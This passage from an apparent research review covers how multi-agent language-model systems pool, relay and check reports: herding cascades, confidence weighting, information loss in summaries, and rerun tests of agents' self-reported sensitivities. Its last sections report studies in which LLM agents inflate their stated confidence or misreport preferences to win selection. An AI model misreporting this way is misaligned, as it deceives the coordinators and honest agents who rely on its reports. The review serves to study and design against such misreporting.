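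The study also tested the common instruction to count each source only once. When reports from the same source were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly and so discarded good evidence. Their answers were almost exactly right without the instruction but typically off by about 21 percentage points with it. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction did harm when the reports were independent and helped when they were copies. A coordinator would have to know roughly how much the reports overlap before deciding whether to use it.

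Without such an instruction, some models treat copies as extra evidence. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models judged false claims about invented people. The model phi4 accepted them 33% of the time after one report and 96% of the time after three identical copies. Gemini Pro's acceptance rate rose from 11% to 59% with three copies, and to 100% with three reworded versions.

Software that removes similar-looking reports may not fix this. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) tested one such filter and found that it reacted strongly to how reports were worded but barely to whether they came from the same evidence. Two agents can describe the same sales figures in different words, or reach the same conclusion from different figures. To tell these cases apart, a coordinator needs to know which evidence each agent used.

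### When agents copy each other

Agents that see earlier decisions before making their own can stop adding information. Suppose agents take turns choosing between two suppliers. Each has private evidence that points to the better supplier 70% of the time, and each can see what the earlier agents chose. If the first two choose supplier A, the third has good reason to do the same even if its own evidence favours B, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth agent therefore learns nothing from the third agent's choice and faces the same situation, as does every agent after it. A hundred agents can then agree based on only two pieces of evidence. The first two agents will both be wrong 9% of the time, and everyone after them will follow.

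In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) model each agent as a language model combined with a component that updates probabilities. They prove that a sequence of such agents eventually falls into this pattern, even if the agents share a limited number of their private observations.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment with 13 models. Agents with different invented personalities picked four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some runs, they could also see how many earlier agents had recommended each song. Each of these runs had 720 agents, and the researchers repeated them eight times for each model and each way of showing the counts.

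Seeing the counts changed the results for every model. When the list was also sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who chose independently did, and this held for all 13 models. The recommendations also moved further from independent choices than people's did in the original experiment, about four times as far with sorted lists and nine times as far with unsorted ones. The comparison is only rough because the human participants listened to the music and downloaded songs. More capable models were less prone to herding, and GPT-5 came close to the human level with sorted lists.

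Agents may copy most when the group most needs independent opinions. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested twelve models and found that each tended to conform to the group more on harder tasks. Models that could reliably solve the tasks alone gave in to the group about 10% of the time, compared with 32% for people in a 1951 experiment.

A coordinator can prevent some copying by collecting every agent's estimate before showing it anyone else's. In a protocol with repeated rounds, only the first-round estimates are made without seeing others'. Copying is less of a problem when agents report on their own behaviour. If a retailer reads that others are stocking up and will order more as a result, its revised report is accurate, and the effect should be included in the feedback calculation.

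### Weighting by confidence and using disagreement

If some agents are more reliable than others, equal votes waste information. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the best weights from each agent's accuracy. With two possible answers, an agent's weight is the logarithm of the odds that it is right. An agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one agent of the first kind outvotes five of the second. This result depends on the agents' errors being independent.

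When a coordinator has no record of the agents' accuracy, it can weight their answers by their stated confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small test in which GPT-4.1 nano answered each question 16 times. Weighting the answers by confidence beat a simple majority vote, and scores from 0 to 10 worked better than three verbal levels. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which weighting by confidence worked slightly better after researchers corrected for the models' overconfidence.

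The benefit of weighting votes by confidence depends on whether confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares models with nearly identical accuracy and finds that some gain much more from confidence weighting than others. If nearly every answer is reported with 95% confidence, the weighted vote is almost the same as an unweighted one. Weighting also creates an incentive to exaggerate, because reporting higher confidence gives an agent more influence.

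Disagreement between agents can be informative too. Kirtac (2026), in *Learning to Aggregate Zero-Shot LLM Agents for Corporate Disclosure Classification*, had three agents read company announcements and predict whether the share price would rise the next day. One focused on past results, one on the company's outlook and one on risks. A simple statistical model then learned to combine their answers, using their confidence and how far they agreed. These are the results for 3,684 later announcements, with accuracy averaged over the two outcomes:

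| Method | All announcements | All three agree | Two against one | Strong conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single agent | 56.1% | – | – | – |
| Majority vote | 57.3% | 64.2% | 55.8% | 51.7% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 58.4% | – | – | – |
| Trained combination | 61.2% | 65.1% | 60.3% | 58.1% |

The trained combination helped most when the agents disagreed. It could learn, for example, that good past results with a weak outlook tend to precede a fall, a pattern that a majority vote can't represent. The confidence-weighted vote gained only about one percentage point over the majority vote, which is close to the margin of error for a test of this size. Most of the confidence figures came from token probabilities, so the experiment provides little evidence about confidence that agents state in words.

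Learned weights helped here and in the forecasting study by Peng and colleagues, but when Kohli weighted the nine judges by accuracy, their combined accuracy rose by at most 0.2 percentage points on any task. One likely reason is that the judges all answered the same question from the same prompt, whereas Kirtac's agents looked for different things. A coordinator may therefore gain more from asking agents about different parts of a problem than from finding a better formula for combining their answers.

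A wholesaler could also use disagreement to decide how much spare stock to hold. Holding more seems sensible when several agents forecast the same retailer's response and their reports vary widely, but a wholesaler that relied on this spread would hold too little, because it leaves out any error the reports share. If the errors have a correlation of c and there are many reports, the standard deviation of the reports around their own average is only √(1 − c) times the typical error of a single report. That is 71% of the typical error at a correlation of 0.5 and 48% at 0.77.

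## What is lost when a language model merges or relays reports as text?

A numerical rule uses only the parts of a report that fit its formula. If a retailer writes "15 more units if demand rises 10%, but only until our warehouse is full", a rule that adds slopes ignores the warehouse limit. A language model can instead read all the reports and write one summary or one new stock target. The textual version of the Ripple Effect Protocol works this way. In the Beer Game, its costs were slightly lower than the numerical version's, though the difference may have been due to chance.

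### Written criticism in place of a gradient

The protocol's designers compare that version to TextGrad. The preprint *Automatic “Differentiation” via Text* (2024) introduced TextGrad and applied it to prompts, code, molecules and radiotherapy plans. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) published the work in *Nature* as *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback*.

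Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, in which the training software moves every parameter a step in the direction that lowers the error. TextGrad imitates this with written criticism, and treats a model's prompt (its written instructions) as the parameter. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Textual Gradient Work in Federated Learning?*, describe the steps:

1. A language model answers a question using the current prompt.
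2. A second request to a model produces an evaluation of the answer.
3. Further requests turn the evaluation into criticism of the answer, and then into criticism of the prompt behind it.
4. A last request produces a new prompt that takes the criticism into account.

Step 3 plays the part of the chain rule:

∂evaluation/∂prompt = (∂evaluation/∂answer) × (∂answer/∂prompt)

In TextGrad, each term of the chain rule is a piece of written advice, and multiplying terms means sending another request to a language model. *ToolGrad* (2025) notes that these textual gradients are not mathematical gradients, and they lack several properties that make gradients useful for coordination.

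A gradient has a size, so with the same step size, a gradient of −3 produces a change three times as large as a gradient of −1. Advice such as "explain your reasoning more fully" doesn't specify how much to change. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that the analogy between such advice and gradients leaves the step size undefined.

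Gradients can also be added. The two factories that shared a warehouse had gradients of −3 and +1, and the sum of −2 showed which way to move. Instructions such as "be more concise" and "give more detail" can't be added this way. Software for textual gradients "adds" them by joining the texts, as both Melcer and colleagues and *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (2025) describe. The model that reads the joined text then has to resolve any conflict, and may do so differently each time.

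A numerical gradient has an entry for every parameter, but criticism of a prompt may not identify which words to change. *Local Prompt Optimization* (2025) addresses this problem by first marking the words to edit. Yin and Wang (2025), in *LLM-AutoDiff*, split a prompt into instructions, format and examples so that each part gets its own criticism.

If the error is a smooth function, a small enough step against its gradient lowers it, but rewriting a prompt is not guaranteed to. In *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum* (2025), GPT-4o wrote the criticism and GPT-4o-mini solved algebra problems, and accuracy did not converge steadily. When every update used all the examples, accuracy peaked at 50 examples and then dropped, although 110 fitted within the model's input limit. A coordinator that merges many reports in one request could have the same problem.

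Melcer and colleagues tested the analogy more directly by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve prompts for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with unfamiliar operators. If criticism worked like a gradient, training on wrong answers should make a prompt worse. But when they replaced the right answers with wrong ones, they found no significant drop in accuracy on any of the three tasks. Their tests would probably have detected a large drop, but could have missed a modest one. The prompts also did not pick up the wrong answers after ten passes through the same 30 questions, which a neural network would normally memorise.

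One of the best prompts for the logic puzzles included an instruction never to accept "unknown" as an answer, with the false explanation that the puzzles always had definite solutions. The instruction came from criticism that was wrong about one of the puzzles, but it raised accuracy because "unknown" was rarely the right answer.

TextGrad-style feedback often helps. On the arithmetic task, it produced better prompts than a model that tried to improve them without seeing any examples. But Melcer and colleagues think most of the gain comes from general advice, such as reasoning step by step, and little from lessons about particular questions. A model that merges sensitivity reports could likewise write a sensible stock target while making little use of the reports.

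### Merging prompts from several clients

Chen and colleagues ran the closest available test of merging by summary. They adapted TextGrad to federated learning, in which several parties (clients) improve a shared system without exchanging their data. Each client uses its own examples to improve a prompt, then sends the prompt to a server, which merges the prompts into one and returns it to every client for the next round.

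The researchers compared two ways of merging, using Llama 3.1 8B and three clients. The server either joined the prompts end to end or had a language model summarise them:

| Task | Accuracy, prompts joined | Accuracy, prompts summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 90% | 88% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 69% | 55% |
| School maths problems | 94% | 92% |

The summarising model was told to preserve all the original information, so asking a model not to lose anything is evidently not enough. The accuracies are indirect evidence because they don't show which instructions disappeared. They may also understate the risk for sensitivity reports. Chen and colleagues print an example of a joined prompt, and much of it repeats the same advice to explain the reasoning clearly and concisely. A summary can cut repetition without losing much, but reports from ten retailers with ten different slopes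 repeat each other much less.

Joining avoids this loss, but the text gets longer with every client. Chen and colleagues show that it can exceed the 8,192-token limit of the original GPT-4. Newer models accept far more text, so cost and the difficulty of using long inputs are now the more likely obstacles.

Chen and colleagues blame the poor summaries on information that is too dense in some places. They measure density by surprisal:

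surprisal of a word = −log₂ P(word, given the words before it)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits. Text spreads its information evenly if surprisal varies little from word to word. The proposed remedy adds one sentence to the summarising instructions that tells the model to apply "Uniform Information Density Principles". In the reported tests, this improved accuracy on counting and school maths, but not on multi-step arithmetic, where summarising had lowered accuracy the most. When each client had a different task, average accuracy rose by only one or two percentage points, which was about the normal variation in the results.

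When the researchers divided one dataset among more clients, accuracy fell sharply. Each client then had fewer examples, so merging may not have caused the drop, and elsewhere the paper describes adding clients as helpful up to a point. In a separate test on harder problems, GPT-4o was less accurate with three merged prompts than with one prompt trained on all the data for spatial reasoning (40% against 53%), logic puzzles (30% against 37%) and multi-constraint puzzles (27% against 33%). On advanced maths, it was slightly more accurate with the merged prompts (50% against 46%).

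### What no later step can restore

A more capable summariser might reduce some of these losses, but it can't recover what the agents never wrote down. Suppose that if demand rose by 10%, from 100 units to 110, one retailer would order 15 more units and another would order 5 more. Both write "I would order somewhat more." A coordinator that reads only this sentence can't tell them apart. If it is also told that half of all retailers respond each way, its best forecast is 10 extra units for each, which is wrong by 5 units in both cases.

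Information theorists call the general rule the data-processing inequality. If a summary depends on an agent's decision only through the agent's message, then:

information in the summary about the decision ≤ information in the message about the decision

Distinguishing the two retailers in the example takes one bit of information, which the sentence doesn't contain. Rereading or rewriting the sentence won't supply it, but the coordinator could still get it by asking again or looking at past orders, because these are new sources of information.

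The rule applies to arithmetic too. Adding 15 and 5 gives 20, and nobody can work out from the 20 which retailer wanted more. A wholesaler loading one truck for both doesn't need to know. The lost information matters only if it affects the receiver's decision. Chu and Shen measure this effect as reporting loss, the extra prediction error that remains when agents send perfectly accurate probabilities instead of their evidence. The loss is zero for three independent sensors that monitor one machine, so probabilities are enough there, but it is one bit for the two agents that each know one connector type. In nine tasks with different theoretical losses, the measured penalty for Qwen3.5-27B was always within about 0.03 bits of the theoretical value.

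A summary loses little by omitting what its reader can infer. *An information theoretic model for summarization, and some basic results* (Graves, Ning and Basu, 2019) gives the example of a weather report that lists a typhoon, high winds, heavy rain, low visibility and strong ultraviolet light. A summary can leave out the wind and rain, because a typhoon implies them, but should keep the ultraviolet light. In the paper's model, the loss for each fact is its importance multiplied by the probability that a reader of the summary would assign to its being false.

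Omitting a rare exception therefore causes a large loss when the exception applies. Suppose 5% of retailers have a full warehouse and can't order more, regardless of demand. If a summary doesn't mention warehouses, its reader will assume a 5% chance that any given retailer's warehouse is full. For a retailer whose warehouse is full, the omission loses 95% of that fact's importance.

Text can easily carry a sensitivity. *StateBridge* (2026) calculates that 64 tokens from a vocabulary of about 150,000 can carry at most about 1,101 bits, or about 17 bits per token. A slope between 0 and 9.99, given to two decimal places, needs only 10 bits. The two retailers' sentence is uninformative because neither retailer stated its sensitivity as a number.

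According to *PACE* (2026), Tran and Kiela use the same inequality to argue that passing reasoning between agents can't beat giving one agent the same total amount of reasoning. Their argument assumes that the single agent doesn't get worse as its input gets longer. Several agents could still do better when each holds different information, as competing retailers do.

### What happens to a report that agents relay

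In a supply chain, a retailer's report may reach the factory only through the wholesaler and the distributor. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied much longer chains. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate libraries and told it to share the important parts with the next agent. A fresh copy of the model received the message with the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They repeated the whole chain 100 times and tracked 26 details:

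| Kind of detail | How well it survived |
|---|---|
| Name of the city | Present in every final message |
| Sums of money and quantities | More than half survived |
| Dates | 35% survived |
| Result of a council vote | 30% survived |
| Percentages, hedges, claims, quotations and durations | Under 25% survived, and half were gone within one to three steps |

On average, 8.8 of the 26 details remained, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The messages shrank to about 50 words. Asking the model to rewrite the final message for a human reader recovered almost none of the lost details, as the data-processing inequality would suggest.

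If quantities generally survive better than percentages, a report such as "If demand increases by 10%, increase order by 15 units" would often keep the 15 but lose the 10%, and the factory would read a conditional statement as a plan. But this pattern comes from one article, in which the quantities described the project itself and most of the percentages came from a survey. The details may have survived because of their place in the story rather than the type of number. The instruction to share the important parts also encouraged cuts.

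In a second experiment, hedges changed differently. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a 0-to-10 assertiveness scale, the gap between the most and least assertive versions shrank from 4.81 points to 0.60, as tentative texts became more confident and confident ones less so, and all ten ended up near 4.4. If an order that "might" go ahead and one that "certainly" will both arrive as "expected", a table that converts phrases to numbers will give them the same number, however carefully it was fitted.

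Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, found that texts drifted towards typical levels of positivity, difficulty and length as models relayed them. In *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026), a series of agents that judged whether claims were true mostly gave middling verdicts, while a single agent used more of the scale. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes a system whose answers presented stated facts, inferences and uncertain claims with equal confidence.

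Minority views tend to disappear as well. Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed a balanced text with three perspectives on the use of personal data, and on average fewer than one of the three remained at the end. Only 59% of the final messages still included the point that the choice involved trade-offs. In another experiment, the relayed text contained four arguments about a policy. The stronger arguments kept 25% of their key content and the weaker ones 14%.

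Putting arguments in the same text seemed to be part of the problem. The weaker arguments kept about 15 percentage points less in a shared text than when they were passed on alone, while the stronger ones kept 3 points less. With only eight arguments, this difference could be chance. If nine retailers plan to order more and one plans to cancel, a summary may be most likely to omit the cancellation, even though the supplier may need that detail most.

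Conditions can weaken without disappearing when agents relay them. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines what happens to fixed restrictions when one agent hands work to another. Summarising can turn an instruction to stop into a caveat, and repeated agreement can hide dissent behind an apparent consensus. For example, a retailer's "we will not buy above $12" could become "the retailer is concerned about price".

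Much of the information loss seems to come from summarising summaries. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested what six models passed on when one agent took over from another. All six lost information, but most of the loss went away when the agents wrote each summary from the original record instead of the previous summary. A coordinator can work from the original reports if it stores them all. In a network where agents talk only to their neighbours, distant agents never see the originals unless the messages include them.

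### Fields, symbols and internal states

Structured messages can stop a language model from altering numbers as it passes them on. In Chu and Shen's experiments with factual messages, the agents chose which facts to send, but software copied the values. A wholesaler's agent could likewise decide which retailers' reports matter to the distributor, while software copies the slopes unchanged.

The format of the fields matters. In one of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent held a table of 16 or 64 yes-or-no decisions, and another knew which entry mattered. With messages limited to 64 tokens, sending labelled entries one at a time gave 74 right answers out of 100. Packing the whole table into a compact code gave 50 out of 50. Asking for the relevant entry first gave 100 out of 100. Similarly, a supplier may do better to ask a retailer "What would you order if demand were 110?" than to request all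 of the retailer's sensitivities.

Compact codes are harder to read. With a table of 1,024 entries, the code still fit into 256 tokens, but Qwen3.5-27B gave only 22 right answers out of 25. It needed a larger reasoning allowance to get all 25. Asking first can also fail, as when a smaller model, Gemma 4 E4B, left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges.

*Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses symbolic vectors, which are lists of up to 256 numbers. Each attribute and each value has its own random list. The software combines each attribute with its value by a reversible operation, then adds the pairs together into one message. A receiver reverses the operation for the attribute it wants and looks for the closest value in a shared dictionary. Long random lists barely resemble one another, so the pairs can share a message without much interference.

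Song and colleagues mostly tested agents that learn by trial and error in simple games, not language models. In one corridor task, their agents scored 100 without interference and 92.7 when an attacker distorted the messages. A rival method that used learned vectors scored 99.3 without interference and 0 under attack. The advantage was smaller in other games and sometimes vanished.

Agents that send text over the internet seldom face this sort of distortion, so the main gain may not matter much to them. But they would all still need the same dictionary, their software would have to sort continuous quantities such as slopes into intervals, and they couldn't send an exception that has no dictionary entry.

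Agents could also exchange internal states instead of text, such as a model's activations or its cache of intermediate results. *Beyond tokens* (2026) puts the raw capacity of one internal state at more than 40,000 bits, compared with 15 to 17 for a token. It also estimates that communicating in text takes about twice as much computation as writing the message alone, because the receiver has to process every token again. Sending internal states avoids most of this reprocessing.

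Capacity is a poor guide to usefulness, since most of those bits may be irrelevant to the decision. Some models hold better information about their accuracy than they state, so their internal states might also contain a better estimate of their sensitivity than their reports do, but this is speculation. Compatibility is a more immediate problem, because *StateBridge* first has to fit a mapping between the sender's internal states and the receiver's. People also can't read the messages, which would make a dispute over an order hard to settle.

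Prose needs no mapping or shared dictionary, and it can include causes and exceptions that nobody designed a field for. A retailer might write "15 more units if demand rises 10%, but not if the rise comes from the festival, because those customers leave on Monday". A form with fields for the change in demand and the change in the order would record only the 10% and the 15. The explanation would also help the supplier decide something the form doesn't cover, such as what to deliver on Tuesday.

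A message can contain both the numbers and the retailer's note in its original wording, and software can copy them from agent to agent. If a model along the way summarises the note and leaves out the festival, the next agent can still read the original.

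## How can a report be checked and corrected before others rely on it?

Software that copies a report unchanged also copies any mistakes the agent made in it. Anyone who can rerun the agent can check for such mistakes with a simple experiment.

### Testing one report

1. Choose one condition and the size of the change, such as demand rising from 100 units to 110, and keep everything else the agent sees the same.
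2. Ask for the report in one conversation.
3. Run the agent in new conversations with the condition raised and lowered.
4. Repeat the runs to average out the variation in its decisions.
5. Compare the results with the report.

The new conversations matter because an agent that can see its own forecast may change its behavior to match it. Mayne and colleagues reran their models in new conversations for a similar reason, to keep the original prediction from biasing the new one.

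Take the agent that orders 120 units at a demand of 100 and says it would order 15 more at 110, a reported slope of 1.5. A tester runs it 30 times at a demand of 90 and 30 times at 110, and the average order is 24 units higher at 110. The measured slope is 24 / 20 = 1.2. If single orders have a standard deviation of 12 units, the standard error of that slope is:

√(12²/30 + 12²/30) / 20 = 0.15

The plausible range is about 0.9 to 1.5, so the report is probably too high but could still be right, though only barely. The tester would need about 63 runs at each level to detect a gap of 0.3 four times out of five. Testing at 80 and 120 instead would halve the standard error without extra runs, but only if the agent's response is linear over that range.

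The report could also be right if the agent responds more to a rise in demand than to a fall. Suppose its average orders were 111 at a demand of 90, 120 at 100 and 135 at 110. The slope from 90 to 110 is 1.2, but the agent orders 15 more units when demand rises from 100 to 110, as it said, and only 9 fewer when demand falls to 90. A third set of runs, at 100, would show this difference.

The tester can check the sign of a reported effect as well as its size. A report with the wrong sign is worse than no report, because a supplier that believes it will prepare for the opposite of what happens. If the agent has reported on several conditions, the tester can also check whether it ranked them correctly. If the agent stated a threshold of $12, the tester can run it at $11 and $13. If it stays with its supplier at both prices, the threshold is above $13, and the tester can narrow it down by repeatedly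 testing the middle of the remaining range. Four such steps reduce an $8 range to 50 cents, though each step takes many runs if the agent's choices vary.

The closest published test of this kind is *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026), which gave ten models that read both text and images only part of the available information, such as a film's plot summary without its poster. Each model named the film's genres and predicted its answer if it could also see the poster. The researchers then supplied the poster. The models typically predicted a different answer for under 10% of films, but their answers changed for 70%. Across four tasks, actual changes outnumbered predicted ones in 78 of 80 comparisons. If agents in a supply chain understated their sensitivity this badly, their reports would make the chain look much more stable than it is.

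### Correcting later reports

With enough tests of one agent, a coordinator can also correct reports it hasn't tested. Suppose it has 40 past cases with both a reported and a measured slope. The reports average 1.4 and the measurements 1.0, both have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the correlation between them is .54, the figure Plunkett and colleagues found for attribute weights. The line that best predicts the measured slope is:

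corrected slope = 1.0 + 0.54 × (reported slope − 1.4)

The correction changes a reported slope of 1.5 to 1.05 and a reported 3 to 1.86. It removes the average overstatement and pulls extreme reports towards the middle, because error probably accounts for some of their distance from the average. If the correlation were zero, every report would become 1.0 and the coordinator would have no reason to collect them.

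The 0.54 in the formula has a standard error of about 0.14 when estimated from 40 cases and 0.30 when estimated from ten. Testing more cases reduces this error more than running each case more times, because noise in the measured slopes mostly averages out across cases. For example, replacing 40 cases of 60 runs each with 240 cases of ten runs each would roughly halve the standard error while keeping the total at 2,400 runs.

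The coordinator also has to collect later reports the same way it collected those used for the fit. For example, a correction fitted to averages of ten reports would shrink a single report too little.

A new version of the model could make the correction wrong. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a correction survives an update, but *Strangers to Themselves* reports a related problem. Training a model on records of its own behaviour helped it predict some of that behaviour, but also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it had behaved before the training. It would be sensible to repeat a sample of the old tests after every update and refit the line if the new results fall far from it.

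### How the test can mislead

**Asking for a report can change the decision.** In the Ripple Effect Protocol, agents produce their decision and report together. When Javadov and colleagues added a request for a self-report, the models' genre lists changed for about 60% of films, counting even one added or dropped genre as a change. On the other tasks, between 4% and 19% of answers changed. The gap between predicted and actual changes remained when the researchers used the same kind of prompt for both sides of the comparison.

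Asking a model for reasons before its decision seems particularly likely to change the decision. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three models answer survey questions about affordable housing. Answers that followed an explanation differed from direct answers in 21% to 35% of cases. Some of these differences were due to chance, because the models' answers varied between runs, but fewer answers differed when the models answered first and explained afterwards.

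Having a model write its reasons may change the sensitivity the tester wants to measure. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) covers models that predict shoppers' behavior. In one task, the most informative feature was how often a customer had used vouchers. Its rank correlation with the model's score was .52 without a written rationale and .19 with one.

Asking for a report does not always change a model's behavior. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a request for an explanation shifted the risky choices of conversational models, but more than half of the reasoning models stayed stable. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asking for a confidence rating left accuracy unchanged on eight tasks. The safest approach is to test the agent with the prompt it uses at work. If it normally writes a report with each order, it should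 also write one in the tests.

**The wording and order of questions can change a model's answers.** The prompts for the film task said that repeating the same genres was the expected answer if the poster would add nothing. Without that sentence, two models predicted a change for 32% of films instead of 10%. The actual share was 69%. In the housing survey, Qwen 2.5 14B estimated that homeowners would object to a nearby project more strongly than renters by 0.24 points on a four-point scale, but swapping the order of two sets of questions moved that estimate by 0.37 points. A tester should therefore try several wordings and count the spread in the answers as part of the error.

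**Unrealistic inputs can make an agent behave differently than it would on real ones.** If the tester changes today's demand to 110 but leaves a sales history and forecast that imply demand of 100, the agent may respond to the contradiction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that Matton and colleagues' method of editing one concept at a time produced medically inconsistent patients when applied to breast cancer records. Comparing real records avoids this problem, but they usually differ from each other in several ways at once.

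**Conditions interact.** Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, measured sensitivities in about 140,000 choices between a standard product and a premium one. They raised the premium price in ten steps, up to double, and described the purchase either as a treat or as a practical necessity. In simplified form, their regression was:

preference for premium = b₀ + b₁ × treat + b₂ × log(price multiplier) + b₃ × treat × log(price multiplier)

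Here "treat" is 1 or 0, b₂ is the price sensitivity for practical purchases, and b₃ is how much that sensitivity changes for treats. The change depended on the model and the wording. One set of phrases about the shopper's aims made Gemma 3 27B less sensitive to price and Qwen 3 8B more sensitive. A single slope can't describe an agent whose price sensitivity differs between treats and practical purchases. Measuring b₃ as precisely as an ordinary slope takes about four times as many runs.

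### When is it better to measure than to ask?

A report takes one request to the model and the test above takes 60, but the test is much more accurate. In the example, the corrected report of 1.05 has a typical error of about 0.42, compared with 0.15 for the measured slope of 1.2. Weighting the two by their reliability gives 1.18, so the report barely changes the estimate.

We can work out how many runs a corrected report is worth:

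runs = 4σ²r² / [h²s²(1 − r²)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of single orders, r is the correlation between reported and true slopes, h is the gap between the two demand levels, and s is the standard deviation of true slopes across cases. With h at 20 and s at 0.5, the results are:

| Standard deviation of single orders | Runs a report is worth, correlation .54 | Runs a report is worth, correlation .74 |
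|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 12 units | 2.4 | 7 |
| 30 units | 15 | 44 |

For an agent that behaves consistently, a single run at each demand level is more informative than its report. Reports are more useful when the agent is erratic, though an erratic agent may also describe itself less accurately. The correlations come from choices between products, so they could be quite different for orders.

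A tester can measure several conditions in the same runs instead of doing 60 runs for each. The tester raises or lowers each condition at random in every run, as the hotel audit did with its seven features, and then estimates all the slopes together. This works well if the conditions don't interact much.

Measurements help only if the tests resemble the situation that matters. *Strangers to Themselves* compared ways of predicting when a model would misbehave, give in to pressure or make mistakes. A model's own forecasts from a description had a correlation of .04 with its behaviour. Running the model on newly generated scenarios of the same kind was the most expensive method, but its correlation was only .14. The average measured behaviour of other models predicted best, at .53. A coordinator that can't test one retailer's agent might therefore learn more from tests of similar agents than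 from the retailer's report, except where that retailer is unusual.

In other cases, testing can't replace a report. A competitor won't hand over its agent for testing, and a copy of the model without the competitor's private data may behave differently. A report can also reveal conditions that a tester doesn't know to vary, such as a warehouse lease that ends in March or a contract that caps spending.

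A firm could also test its own agent and send other firms the measured slope. That should be more accurate than the agent's guess, but the others would still have to trust the firm.

### Agents with a reason to misstate

Retailers that expect a shortage may exaggerate their needs to get more stock. If the wholesaler gives priority to whoever reports the strongest response to demand, honest retailers get less.

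Language models respond to this kind of incentive. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six agents each found material for a web query and stated how likely it was to be relevant. A coordinator would use the material from the two most confident agents. When told that selection brought a reward, the agents raised their stated confidence by 22 percentage points on average. Adding a proper scoring rule, which rewards accurate probabilities, reduced the increase to 7 points, but about half of the agents that could gain a place by exaggerating still did so.

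A scoring rule alone fails because it barely penalizes a small lie. Under the Brier score, exaggerating by d adds d² times the score's weight to the expected penalty. If an agent believes its material has a 62% chance of being relevant but must report 66% to be selected, the lie adds only 0.04², or 0.0016, times the weight. If selection is worth 1, the weight would have to exceed 625 to deter the lie, and deterring an agent closer to the cutoff would take an even larger weight.

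One remedy is to cancel the reward for being selected, so that only the score remains. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) introduced such scoring rules for advisers who care which decision follows from their advice. Zhou and colleagues add a penalty for displacing others. Suppose an agent whose material has a true 45% chance of being relevant exaggerates and displaces an agent with a 50% chance. Its penalty is 0.50, but its expected reward for relevance is only 0.45, so it loses by being selected.

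Cancelling the reward cut average misreporting from 33 percentage points under the scoring rule to about 1, with or without the displacement charge. But in this test, software showed the agents the expected payoff of every report they could make. The coordinator also has to know what selection is worth to each agent. When its estimate was off by 5%, simulated agents that maximised their payoffs produced the same selection as honest reports only about 15% of the time without the displacement charge, and 46.5% of the time with it. A wholesaler is unlikely to know that accurately what scarce stock is worth to each retailer.

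Scoring reports requires checking them, but a coordinator doesn't have to check every one. If it checks 10% of reports at random and multiplies the resulting payments by ten, an agent's expected payment is the same as if every report were checked. The payments become much less predictable, however. In the two tasks Zhou and colleagues studied, their variance was 15 to 30 times that of full checking. Checking a sensitivity report would mean running a rerun test like the one above, which would require access to the agent. The guarantees also don't cover agents that collude or receive outside rewards.

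A rule that makes honesty the best policy doesn't ensure that a model will be honest. In one auction in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), Llama 4 Scout bid its true value in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one. Models also misreport when it doesn't benefit them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested rules that assign agents to places according to their stated preferences. Under one rule, agents that misstated their preferences got places they liked better, but under another they often ended up worse off.

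### Claims about conditions that never occur

Suppose a customer says, "If you raise the price to $12, I will leave." The supplier believes it and keeps the price at $10, so nobody finds out whether the claim was true, and a customer that was bluffing faces no penalty.

In markets that use forecasts to choose between actions, honest forecasting is strictly the best policy only if every action has some chance of being chosen, according to a 2011 theorem described in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021). The supplier would therefore have to charge $12 at random some of the time, even when it expected to lose the customer. If it did so 5% of the time, it would have to multiply the scores from those occasions by 20, which would make payments erratic.

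*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) scores forecasts against a proxy, a separate signal related to the outcome, so that the decision maker can avoid taking actions that look bad. For the supplier, the proxy might be how a similar customer reacted to $12. The proxy must be informative, and whoever provides it must not collude with the forecasters. Wang and Pfeiffer tested the idea on simple simulated learners, not language models.

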